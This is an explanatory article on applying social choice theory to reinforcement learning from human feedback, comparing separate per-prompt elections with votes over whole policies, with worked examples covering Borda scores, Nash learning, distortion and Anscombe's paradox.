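# Voting over whole policies instead of single outputs in reinforcement learning with many stakeholders

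## What is the difference between voting on answers and voting on behaviours?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, or numerical scores for its actions. Developers use it to train both robots and chatbots. For chatbots, the rewards usually come from people's judgements of what the system wrote. When those people disagree, developers have to combine their opinions to train a single system. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, deals with problems of this kind.

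People can vote on an AI system's answers or on its behaviours. In a vote on answers, each prompt (the text a user sends in) is a separate election, and its result has no effect on the others. In a vote on behaviours, each option is a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action or response in every situation the system may meet. Each person in this whole-policy vote compares complete policies by how well they expect to fare under each. Similarly, a town council might vote on a budget line by line or vote on complete budgets.

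To compare complete policies, a person needs a measure of what a policy is worth to them, and that takes a little machinery.

### A boiler, a tenant and a landlord

The standard model is the Markov decision process. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

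Suppose a controller turns the boiler in a shared house on or off every hour. If the boiler is on, the house is warm the next hour; otherwise, it is cold the next hour. The house starts cold. A tenant gets a reward of 3 for every hour the house is warm. The landlord pays for the gas and gets a reward of 2 for every hour the boiler is off.

One possible policy turns the boiler on whenever the house is cold and flips a coin when it is warm. To value this coin-flip policy, the tenant has to weigh rewards now against rewards later, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t hours away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.5, which is much lower than usual but keeps the arithmetic short, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. They add up to 2, so multiplying them all by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. A person's expected return from a policy is the average reward under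 these rescaled weights, also averaged over the policy's coin flips and any chance in the environment.

### The occupancy measure

There is a second route to the same number. Instead of following the rewards hour by hour, count how often each state-action pair occurs, with the same weights. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write this occupancy measure in a form equivalent to

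ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at time t), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Nobody has to add up the infinite series. The frequency of a state equals 1 − γ times the chance of starting there, plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. Write w for the frequency of "warm". The house never starts warm, and it becomes warm only after an hour with the boiler on, so

w = 0.5 × [(1 − w) + 0.5w], which gives w = 0.4.

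The coin splits that 0.4 evenly between "on" and "off".

| State and action | Frequency | Tenant's reward | Landlord's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, on | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| cold, off | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| warm, on | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| warm, off | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |

The expected return is the dot product of the frequency column and a reward column, which is the sum of their row-by-row products. The tenant gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, and the landlord gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Adding the discounted rewards hour by hour and multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives the same result, because the dot product only groups the same terms by pair instead of by hour. If V is the tenant's total discounted reward from a warm hour onwards and U is the total from a cold one, then U = 0.5V and V = 3 + 0.5 × (0.5V + 0.5U). So V = 4.8 and U = 2.4, and U times 1 − γ is 1.2.

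The policy can also be recovered from the table by dividing each frequency by the total for its state. This gives 0.6/0.6 = 1 for "on" when cold and 0.2/0.4 = ½ for "on" when warm. The method fails only for states that the policy never reaches. If the boiler is always off, the house is never warm, so the frequencies don't show what the controller would do in a warm house. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, allow any choice in such states, since it doesn't affect what happens. They also replace discounting with the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair. By that measure, the coin-flip policy keeps the house warm two thirds of the time, because the cold start no longer counts.

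The boiler has four deterministic policies, meaning policies without coin flips. Two of them never turn it on from a cold start, so they have the same occupancy measure. That leaves three distinct points: always on, always off, and "thermostat" (on when cold, off when warm). Every other policy's occupancy measure lies in the triangle between them. The coin-flip policy, for instance, is 40% of the way from thermostat to always on. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general result that the achievable occupancy measures form the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, that is, those points and everything between them. This set is called the occupancy polytope. Each person's expected return is a linear function on it, so each person has at least one favourite policy at a corner.

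### A language model as the one-step case

A language model is a simpler case of the same setup. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses D for the distribution of prompts x and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The next prompt is drawn from D regardless of the model's last response, so every time step has the same distribution, discounting makes no difference, and the occupancy measure is D(x) × π(y | x). If 30% of prompts ask about a medical symptom and the model answers those bluntly 40% of the time, the pair "symptom, blunt" has frequency 0.12.

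The boiler's policy affected how often the house was warm. In the one-step view, a chatbot's policy cannot affect how often a prompt turns up; it only determines how often the chatbot gives each response to that prompt. This makes it possible to hold a separate election for each prompt. People can judge two answers to the symptom question without knowing how the model answers anything else, whereas the value to the tenant of turning the boiler on in a cold hour depends on what the controller does once the house is warm.

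In long conversations, holding D fixed is only an approximation. Halpern and colleagues let a prompt contain the whole history of a dialogue, but that history includes the model's own earlier replies, so a different policy would lead to different prompts. The approximation is probably poor for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

### Voting on a short list

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives.

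| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, B wins with 9 first places, against 8 for A and 6 for C. The Borda score of an alternative is the number of alternatives that a voter ranks below it, summed over voters, so here a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1. C wins with 25 points, 12 from its six first places and 13 from its thirteen second places, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff drops the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. C is dropped, four of its voters move to A and two to B, and A wins 12 to 11.

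Head-to-head majority votes don't produce a winner either. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a majority cycle, in which no alternative beats every other, so there is no Condorcet winner.

A better voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and ranking A against B solely by how voters rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the last condition must be relaxed, so that the ranking of A against B depends in part on the other alternatives. For AI systems, the choice of which alternatives to include can therefore affect the result.

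### Why not just add up the rewards?

The tenant and the landlord share a house, a boiler and the physics of how the boiler heats the house. They differ only in their rewards. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) extend this setup to any number of people and seek one policy on behalf of all of them.

The obvious approach without voting is to add up everyone's rewards and choose the policy with the highest total. Alamdari and colleagues object that the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards, as the boiler example shows.

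| Policy | Tenant | Landlord | Sum | Sum with tenant's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always on | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| thermostat | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| always off | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the original numbers, the boiler stays off forever. If the tenant's rewards are doubled, from 3 to 6 per warm hour, it stays on forever. But the tenant still ranks the three policies in the same order, with always on first, so someone watching the tenant operate the boiler couldn't tell whether the reward was 3 or 6. Behaviour reveals a reward function at best up to a positive multiple and an added constant. If the rewards are inferred from behaviour, the scale that decides the outcome is therefore an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote them down. Alamdari and colleagues add that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted whether one person's utility can be compared with another's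 at all.

A natural fix is to rescale everyone's returns so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the boiler example, the thermostat then gives the tenant 2/3 and the landlord 1/3, and each of the other two policies gives one person 1 and the other 0. All three policies total 1, and so does every policy in between, because returns are linear on the triangle. Both earlier verdicts therefore came only from the units. In less symmetrical cases one policy does have the highest rescaled total, but choosing it on that basis assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everybody, which may well be false. Alamdari and colleagues also rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, but their voting rules use only each person's ranking of policies, which rescaling doesn't change.

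A simulation gives their objection some practical support. A planner monitored five warehouses for people with penalties of different sizes, and the policy with the highest total achieved it by almost ignoring one person.

Still, a rule that uses only rankings ignores the size of the rewards, which is what should decide when a cold house would make the tenant ill and save the landlord only a little money. Someone with a trustworthy common scale has a good reason to add up the rewards instead. The case for voting is strongest where no such scale exists, and opinions about how a chatbot should talk seem to be a clear example.

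### What goes on the ballot?

Conitzer and colleagues treat which alternatives people should vote on as an open question for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The ballot could list every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, which they dismiss as "conceptually intractable". It could instead list all possible responses to a prompt, or only a few sampled ones, as in most current training. It could also list probability distributions over responses, which would let a model vary its answer to a controversial question. They concede that voting on responses leaves open how to generalise beyond a single prompt.

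In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) treat each prompt together with its response as one alternative to vote on. They do this because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to produce a score for any prompt-response pair, including pairs that no rater has seen, whereas an election only picks a winner from a fixed list. This puts all prompts on one scale, but it assumes that a good recipe and a good legal answer are comparable, and raters normally compare only responses to the same prompt. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) has people vote on trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a system runs through. A trajectory is still only a single run of a policy, which is the rule that generates the runs.

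Alamdari and colleagues apply voting to whole policies, represented as points in the occupancy polytope. Suppose 70% of prompts ask for a recipe and 30% ask about a symptom. Compared with policy Q, policy P gives one user 1 unit more reward on each recipe and 4 units less on each symptom. If each type of prompt has its own election, she votes for P's recipes and Q's medical answers, and both votes count equally. In a whole-policy vote, she votes for Q because P gives her 0.5 units less on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). She has to weigh recipes against symptoms on her own scale, but nobody has to compare her units with anyone else's, and doubling all her rewards would not change her vote.

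Voting on behaviours is difficult because the ballot is so long. Twenty prompts with two candidate responses each already give 2²⁰ deterministic policies, a little over a million, and if policies can randomise, there are infinitely many. Plurality still makes sense in principle, but the Borda score doesn't, because it counts the alternatives ranked below a given one, and on an infinite list that count is usually infinite. Alamdari and colleagues replace the count with a share of the polytope's volume.

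## Do current training methods hold a separate election for each prompt?

In theory, current training methods mostly do hold a separate election for each prompt, though developers rarely think of training as voting. One family of methods compares whole policies, but the standard objectives add up prompt by prompt, so a model that could answer each prompt independently would give the winner of a separate election at every prompt. Real models only approximate this because all their answers come from the same parameters.

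### How a reward model settles disagreements

In RLHF, raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each prompt-response pair a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response y to response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance.

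Fitting one set of scores to all raters' choices treats the raters as noisy copies of one person, whom Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical user". When raters really disagree, often no set of scores matches their choices, so the fit is a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this compromise is a voting rule that ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random candidate response. If the candidates come from a short list and are equally likely, this gives the same ranking as counting the alternatives that voters rank below each response.

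The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and free scores, meaning that one response's score can change without affecting any other. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fix a prompt, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and suppose that developers draw both responses in each pair independently from a distribution μ. Fitting the reward model then means minimising

L(r) = − Σ μ(y) μ(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all y and z.

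At the minimum, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Working it out and dividing by μ(y) gives

Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all z.

The left-hand side is the Borda score of y. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y) because σ is increasing. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

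If all raters agree about a pair, the loss may have no minimum, because widening the gap between the two scores always lowers it slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. The ranking can also change with the candidate distribution μ, for example when near-duplicates of one response are included.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins even though a majority put blue first. Solving the equation above for this case gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40%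 do. Red's score must also account for its unanimous win over green, and no single number can fit both results.

The same thing happened in training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated 2,048 comparisons from these preferences and used RLHF to train a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on them. The model then answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it answered "blue".

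Some developers first replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Blue would then win, but the election would still cover only one prompt.

### What the Borda score leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a rater's contribution to a response's Borda score is a percentile, the share of candidate responses that the rater likes less. A percentile doesn't measure how strongly the rater prefers one response to another. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too rich to qualify for the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant gives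 an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves it out, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

They also tested this in a simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued alternative a at a if it was below 0.8. From 0.8 upwards, half the people valued it at 2a and half at 0, so the average was still a. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score, which drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, while average utility keeps rising.

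Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also point out that ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without scores altogether. They train a preference model that takes a prompt x and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ z | x), the chance that a random person prefers y to z. They then compare two policies by

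P(π ≻ π′) = Σ D(x) π(y | x) π′(z | x) P(y ≻ z | x), summed over all x, y and z.

The averaged comparison of π and π′ is the chance that a random person, at a random prompt, prefers π's response to π′'s. Nash learning seeks the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival. This is a game in which two players each choose a policy, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy scores at least 50% on this comparison against every rival.

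For a single prompt, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Otherwise the lottery mixes several alternatives. The 23 voters of the previous section preferred A to B by 1 vote, B to C by 3 and C to A by 7. In a three-way cycle like this one, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest that it isn't part of, which gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. To check this, compare the lottery with each alternative in turn:

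- Against A, B loses by 1 and C wins by 7, so the average margin is (−1 × 7 + 7 × 1)/11 = 0.
- Against B, A wins by 1 and C loses by 3, so it is (1 × 3 − 3 × 1)/11 = 0.
- Against C, A loses by 7 and B wins by 3, so it is (−7 × 3 + 3 × 7)/11 = 0.

No alternative beats the lottery, so no mixture of them can either. The Borda winner was C, which has the smallest chance here.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces the maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. A model they trained with a related self-play method answered "blue" in the five-person example. When the preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one colour. However, they drop the prompt from their notation early on and use the same prompt in every experiment, so their results are about one election.

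Mixing also makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the population. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle among three responses. Reward-based training produces a policy that always gives one response, and which response it gives changes abruptly when one group's share crosses a third. The Nash solution gives each response with probability close to a third, and these probabilities change gradually as the group sizes change.

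Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. Their best model beat the RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. They caution that the comparison wasn't fair, because the two methods used different learned models of what people prefer.

### When a vote over policies splits into separate elections

Nash learning compares policies over all prompts at once, so it might seem to be a vote on behaviours. But choosing the best whole policy reduces to separate elections under three conditions:

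1. Fixed prompts: the model's responses don't affect which prompts come next.
2. Additive objective: the value of a policy is a sum of terms, one for each prompt, and each term depends only on how the policy responds to that prompt.
3. Unrestricted policy class: the model can combine any response probabilities at one prompt with any response probabilities at the others.

Under these conditions, the value of a policy has the form

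J(π) = Σ D(x) Jₓ(π(· | x)), summed over all x,

where π(· | x) stands for the response probabilities at prompt x. Suppose that some policy has the highest total but isn't the best possible at a prompt x that actually occurs. Replace its response probabilities at x with better ones and leave everything else alone. An unrestricted policy class allows this change. The weights D stay the same because the prompts are fixed, and the terms for other prompts stay the same because the objective is additive. The total therefore rises, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the highest. Conversely, a policy that is best at every prompt maximises every term, and so it maximises the sum.

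The frequency of a prompt therefore doesn't affect which answer wins. If medical questions became twice as common, the winning answer to each would stay the same.

The usual training objectives are all weighted sums over prompts. Each person's expected return is such a sum, so the summed reward is too. Developers also usually subtract a KL penalty, which measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the base model (the model before this stage of training), averaged over prompts. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response y to prompt x by exp(r(x, y)/λ), where r(x, y) is the reward, and then rescales. The best probabilities at one prompt therefore don't depend on the other prompts. A fixed limit on the average divergence would link the prompts, because moving further from the base model at one would leave less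 room to move at others, but Gölz and colleagues note that developers typically use a penalty.

The averaged comparison needs one more step because it depends on a rival policy. The rival's responses can also vary by prompt, so the worst rival does the most damage possible at every prompt. The worst-case result is then a sum of worst cases, one per prompt, so the argument above applies and the Nash solution is a maximal lottery at each prompt. Adding a KL penalty for both players changes the lotteries but keeps them separate.

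Researchers often assume, without proving it, that they can treat each prompt separately. Munos and colleagues analyse their algorithm for one prompt and then apply it separately to every prompt. At each step, the algorithm mixes the current policy with the base model and increases the probability of responses that do well against this mixture. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a separate table of preferences for each prompt, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) assumes that there is only one prompt, to keep the notation simple. Gölz and colleagues also study a single prompt, but they state the underlying assumption that the policy can be optimal at every prompt.

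### Where the conditions fail

In a conversation, the chatbot's replies affect later prompts. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well and could ask the user for more details. Suppose a direct answer satisfies 60% of people, while asking first satisfies 90% if the chatbot uses the details well and 30% if it doesn't. Nobody can tell whether asking first is better without knowing how the chatbot will use the details.

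Shani and colleagues therefore have raters compare complete conversations. Their algorithm still adjusts the policy one turn at a time, but it scores each response by the chance that the finished conversation beats one that a rival policy produced from the start. The rival's conversation may never have reached the same point. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, this approach clearly outperformed methods that treated each turn separately. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several other methods that optimise whole conversations. However, Shani and colleagues only compare conversations with the same opening prompt, so each opening prompt still has its own election.

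The policy class is restricted in every real language model, because training it on one prompt also changes its answers to others. In an extreme case, a model might have a single setting that makes all its answers blunt or all of them gentle. Suppose bluntness gains 1 unit on prompts about recipes and loses 2 on prompts about medical symptoms. The better setting then depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If 70% are about recipes and the rest are about symptoms, blunt is better by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. If the recipe share falls to 60%, gentle is better by 0.2. The reward model also has shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this makes it rank a response below one that everybody likes less.

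Large models are flexible enough to learn to be blunt about recipes and gentle about symptoms. Separate elections probably describe training well when prompts are easy to tell apart and each kind has plenty of training data. The description is less accurate for rare prompts, where the model has to generalise from its answers to other prompts.

The objective isn't additive if it measures how fairly a policy treats people overall. Nash welfare, for example, multiplies people's returns (it is unrelated to Nash learning despite the name). Suppose a nurse and a cook share a chatbot. Half the prompts are about symptoms and half are about recipes, and the nurse and the cook disagree about both.

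| Prompt | Nurse's gain if she gets her way | Cook's gain if he gets his way |
|---|---|---|
| symptom | 4 | 1 |
| recipe | 1 | 4 |

Whoever doesn't get their way gains nothing. If the nurse gets her way on symptoms with probability p, Nash welfare for that prompt is 4p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The same goes for recipes, so separate elections decide each prompt by a coin flip, and each person's expected return is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25. Maximizing Nash welfare over whole policies lets the nurse decide about symptoms and the cook about recipes, which gives each of them an expected return of 2.

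### Two ways to compare whole policies

Rules based on people's votes or rankings of whole policies aren't additive either. This is why the averaged comparison in Nash learning differs from a whole-policy vote, even though both compare two policies across all prompts. Nash learning takes each person's verdict at each prompt and averages the verdicts. In a whole-policy vote, each person averages their own rewards over all the prompts and then gives a single verdict.

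Suppose all users are like the one in the previous section, who preferred policy P's recipes but policy Q overall. P wins the averaged comparison with 70% because 70% of prompts are about recipes, but everyone chooses Q in a vote over whole policies.

Averaged comparisons and a whole-policy vote can give different results even at a single prompt if the policies are random. Suppose one policy always gives a response worth 1 to everybody, and another gives a response worth 2 to everybody with probability 60% and one worth −10 otherwise. The risky policy wins 60% of averaged comparisons, but its expected return is −2.8, so it would lose a whole-policy vote unanimously.

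The website Chatbot Arena uses an averaged comparison to rank complete models. Users submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and choose the better one, and the site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model. The ranking doesn't split into a separate election for each prompt, because the alternatives are a fixed list of whole policies and nobody can combine one model's recipes with another's medical answers. But each vote is about one prompt, so nobody weighs a model's good answers against its bad ones across prompts, as they would in a whole-policy vote.

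### How much welfare can be lost at one prompt?

Comparisons leave out how much people care, but a policy based on them might still do reasonably well. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces, taking the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, another policy could have given people three times the average utility.

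They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. The table gives the approximate bounds for large β and unlimited data.

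| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

β/2 approximates k = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). At β = 5, k is 2.53, so Nash learning always achieves at least 1/k, or 39%, of the highest possible average utility. For RLHF without a KL limit, k² is 6.42 and the guaranteed share is 1/k², or about 16%.

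The proof for Nash learning replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight-line bound. Write U for average utility and ℓ for (σ(β) − ½)/β. For utilities between 0 and 1,

P(y ≻ z) − ½ ≤ β × (¼U(y) − ℓU(z)).

The same bound holds on average when y comes from a lottery. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any response, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least 0, so ¼U(lottery) ≥ ℓU(best). The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals k.

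No method can do better with one comparison per person, because responses with very different average utilities can produce the same data. Suppose that 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority reliably chooses A and the majority only slightly prefers the alternatives. The other responses also tie with one another, so A looks just like the rest, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

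RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit because its scores depend on which pairs raters see. Suppose most comparisons involve a response that the base model almost never gives. The scores of the other responses then mainly reflect how they do against that one, which can put them in the wrong order. If the KL limit keeps the model away from the rare response, training then ranks the others by these misleading scores. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparison data come from the base model, which may be closer to normal practice.

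These bounds are for one prompt. They also hold for the average across prompts if all utilities at all prompts are on one common scale, because a policy that achieves at least 39% of the maximum at each prompt also achieves at least 39% of the maximum average. But raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so they never say how much one prompt matters to them compared with another.

Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 at each prompt would discard this information. The nurse's gains of 4 on symptoms and 1 on recipes would both become 1, and so would the cook's. Adding up the rescaled rewards gives a tie at both prompts, whereas with the original rewards the nurse wins on symptoms and the cook wins on recipes. The Borda score has the same effect, because percentiles cover the same range however much the prompt matters. Rescaling each person's return only once, over whole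 policies, avoids the problem. The nurse's highest possible return is 2.5, so all her rewards are divided by 2.5, and symptoms still matter four times as much to her as recipes.

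## Can a policy win at every prompt and still lose the overall vote?

Yes, voting on each prompt separately can produce a policy that most people like less than its exact opposite, even if everyone cares equally about every prompt and the model has only two possible answers to each.

Suppose three prompts are equally common and the model can answer each with A or B. "ABB" stands for the policy that answers A to the first prompt and B to the other two. Each of five people has a favourite policy and judges any other policy by how often it gives the answer they want.

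| Person | Favourite policy | Wanted answers under AAA | Wanted answers under BBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABB | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | BAB | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | BBA | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | AAA | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | AAA | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 6 |

A wins at every prompt by 3 to 2, because persons 4 and 5 always want it and a different one of the others joins them each time. Separate elections therefore produce AAA. But persons 1, 2 and 3 each get the answer they want at only one prompt under AAA and at two under BBB, so BBB beats AAA by 3 to 2 in a whole-policy vote.

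The averaged comparison still favours AAA. There are 15 equally likely combinations of a person and a prompt, and the person wants A in 9 of them, so AAA wins by 60% to 40%. Nash learning would also choose AAA, since A is the Condorcet winner at each prompt.

### A cycle among policies

A single prompt with two answers cannot have a majority cycle, but the policies do have one.

| Contest | Prompts where the policies differ | Who prefers the first policy | Result |
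|---|---|---|---|
| AAA against AAB | third | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 to 2 |
| AAB against ABB | second | 2, 4 and 5 | 3 to 2 |
| ABB against BBB | first | 1, 4 and 5 | 3 to 2 |
| BBB against AAA | all three | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 to 2 |

Each of the first three contests repeats the election at one prompt. In the last contest, people weigh all three prompts at once, and persons 1, 2 and 3 each accept a loss at one prompt in exchange for gains at the other two.

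AAA loses only to BBB. It beats any policy with one B by 3 to 2, and it beats any policy with two Bs by 2 to 1, with the other two people indifferent. Someone who tested AAA only against policies similar to it would conclude that no policy beats it.

### Anscombe, Ostrogorski and multiple elections

Results like this long predate language models. In 1976, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described how a majority of voters can lose on a majority of issues, as persons 1, 2 and 3 do here. Ostrogorski's paradox is the version with political parties. If voters choose the party they agree with on more issues, they may elect one that takes the minority position on every issue. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Rae and Daudt named this paradox in 1976.

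*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same five voters and defines both paradoxes as head-to-head votes. In Anscombe's paradox, the policy that follows the majority at every prompt loses to its exact opposite. In Ostrogorski's paradox, it loses to at least one other policy, which need not be the opposite. The five-voter example is a case of both.

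*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a different problem, in which the combination of outcomes that wins the separate elections is the one the fewest voters chose in full. If persons 4 and 5 leave, B wins at every prompt by 2 to 1, although BBB is nobody's favourite policy. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters decided on 28 propositions at once, and found that none matched the winning side on all 28.

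This is a weaker objection to separate elections than Anscombe's paradox. Without persons 4 and 5, BBB is a good compromise that gives everyone two of the three answers they want, and no other policy beats it. Brams and colleagues caution that most people may still prefer a combination to the alternatives even if nobody ranks it first. The Los Angeles result isn't very surprising, because 28 propositions allow about 268 million combinations of yes and no. A chatbot answers far more than 28 prompts, so its policy will almost certainly be nobody's exact favourite.

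### The only possible Condorcet winner

A policy that beat every other policy head to head would be an obvious choice. Only one policy could do this if preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants at one prompt doesn't depend on the answers at other prompts.

Suppose that everyone's preferences are separable, that nobody is indifferent between the two answers to any prompt, and that the number of people is odd. Then any Condorcet winner among the deterministic policies must give the majority's answer at every prompt. The proof is short:

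1. Suppose a policy P is a Condorcet winner but gives the minority's answer at some prompt x.
2. Let Q be the policy that gives the majority's answer at x and otherwise matches P.
3. Since preferences are separable, each person compares P and Q by their answers at x alone.
4. A majority prefers Q's answer, so Q beats P. This contradicts the assumption that P is a Condorcet winner.

By the same argument, when prompts have more than two answers, a Condorcet winner's answer to each prompt must beat every other answer to that prompt.

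Baharav and colleagues prove this for people who all weight the prompts the same way. They say the result doesn't extend to people with different weights, but their model lets a person give a prompt zero weight and still count towards the majority there. If everyone gives every prompt some positive weight, the proof also covers people with different weights.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists. In the five-person example, only AAA could have been one, and it lost to BBB, so there is none. Whenever the majority policy loses to a rival, there is also a cycle. Changing the majority policy's answers to the rival's one prompt at a time gives a chain of policies that ends with the rival. Each new policy loses to the one before it, because a minority answer has replaced a majority answer, but the last policy beats the first.

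Checking whether any policy beats the majority policy can be hard, because the number of rivals doubles with each added prompt. Baharav and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-hard even when all prompts count equally, so probably no method is fast in every case. They see an advantage in this, since anyone who wants to overturn the majority policy will also struggle to find one that beats it. This protection is limited, because it is easy to test the policy that makes the opposite choice at every prompt.

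### When the majority policy is safe

Some patterns of opinion rule these paradoxes out. The best-known condition comes from *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (Wagner, 1983). If the majorities at the separate prompts average at least three quarters, the majority policy cannot lose to its opposite. If it did lose, more than half the people would disagree with it on at least half the prompts. Disagreements would then make up more than ½ × ½ = ¼ of all person-prompt pairs, so the average majority would be below three quarters. In the five-person example, the average majority is 60%.

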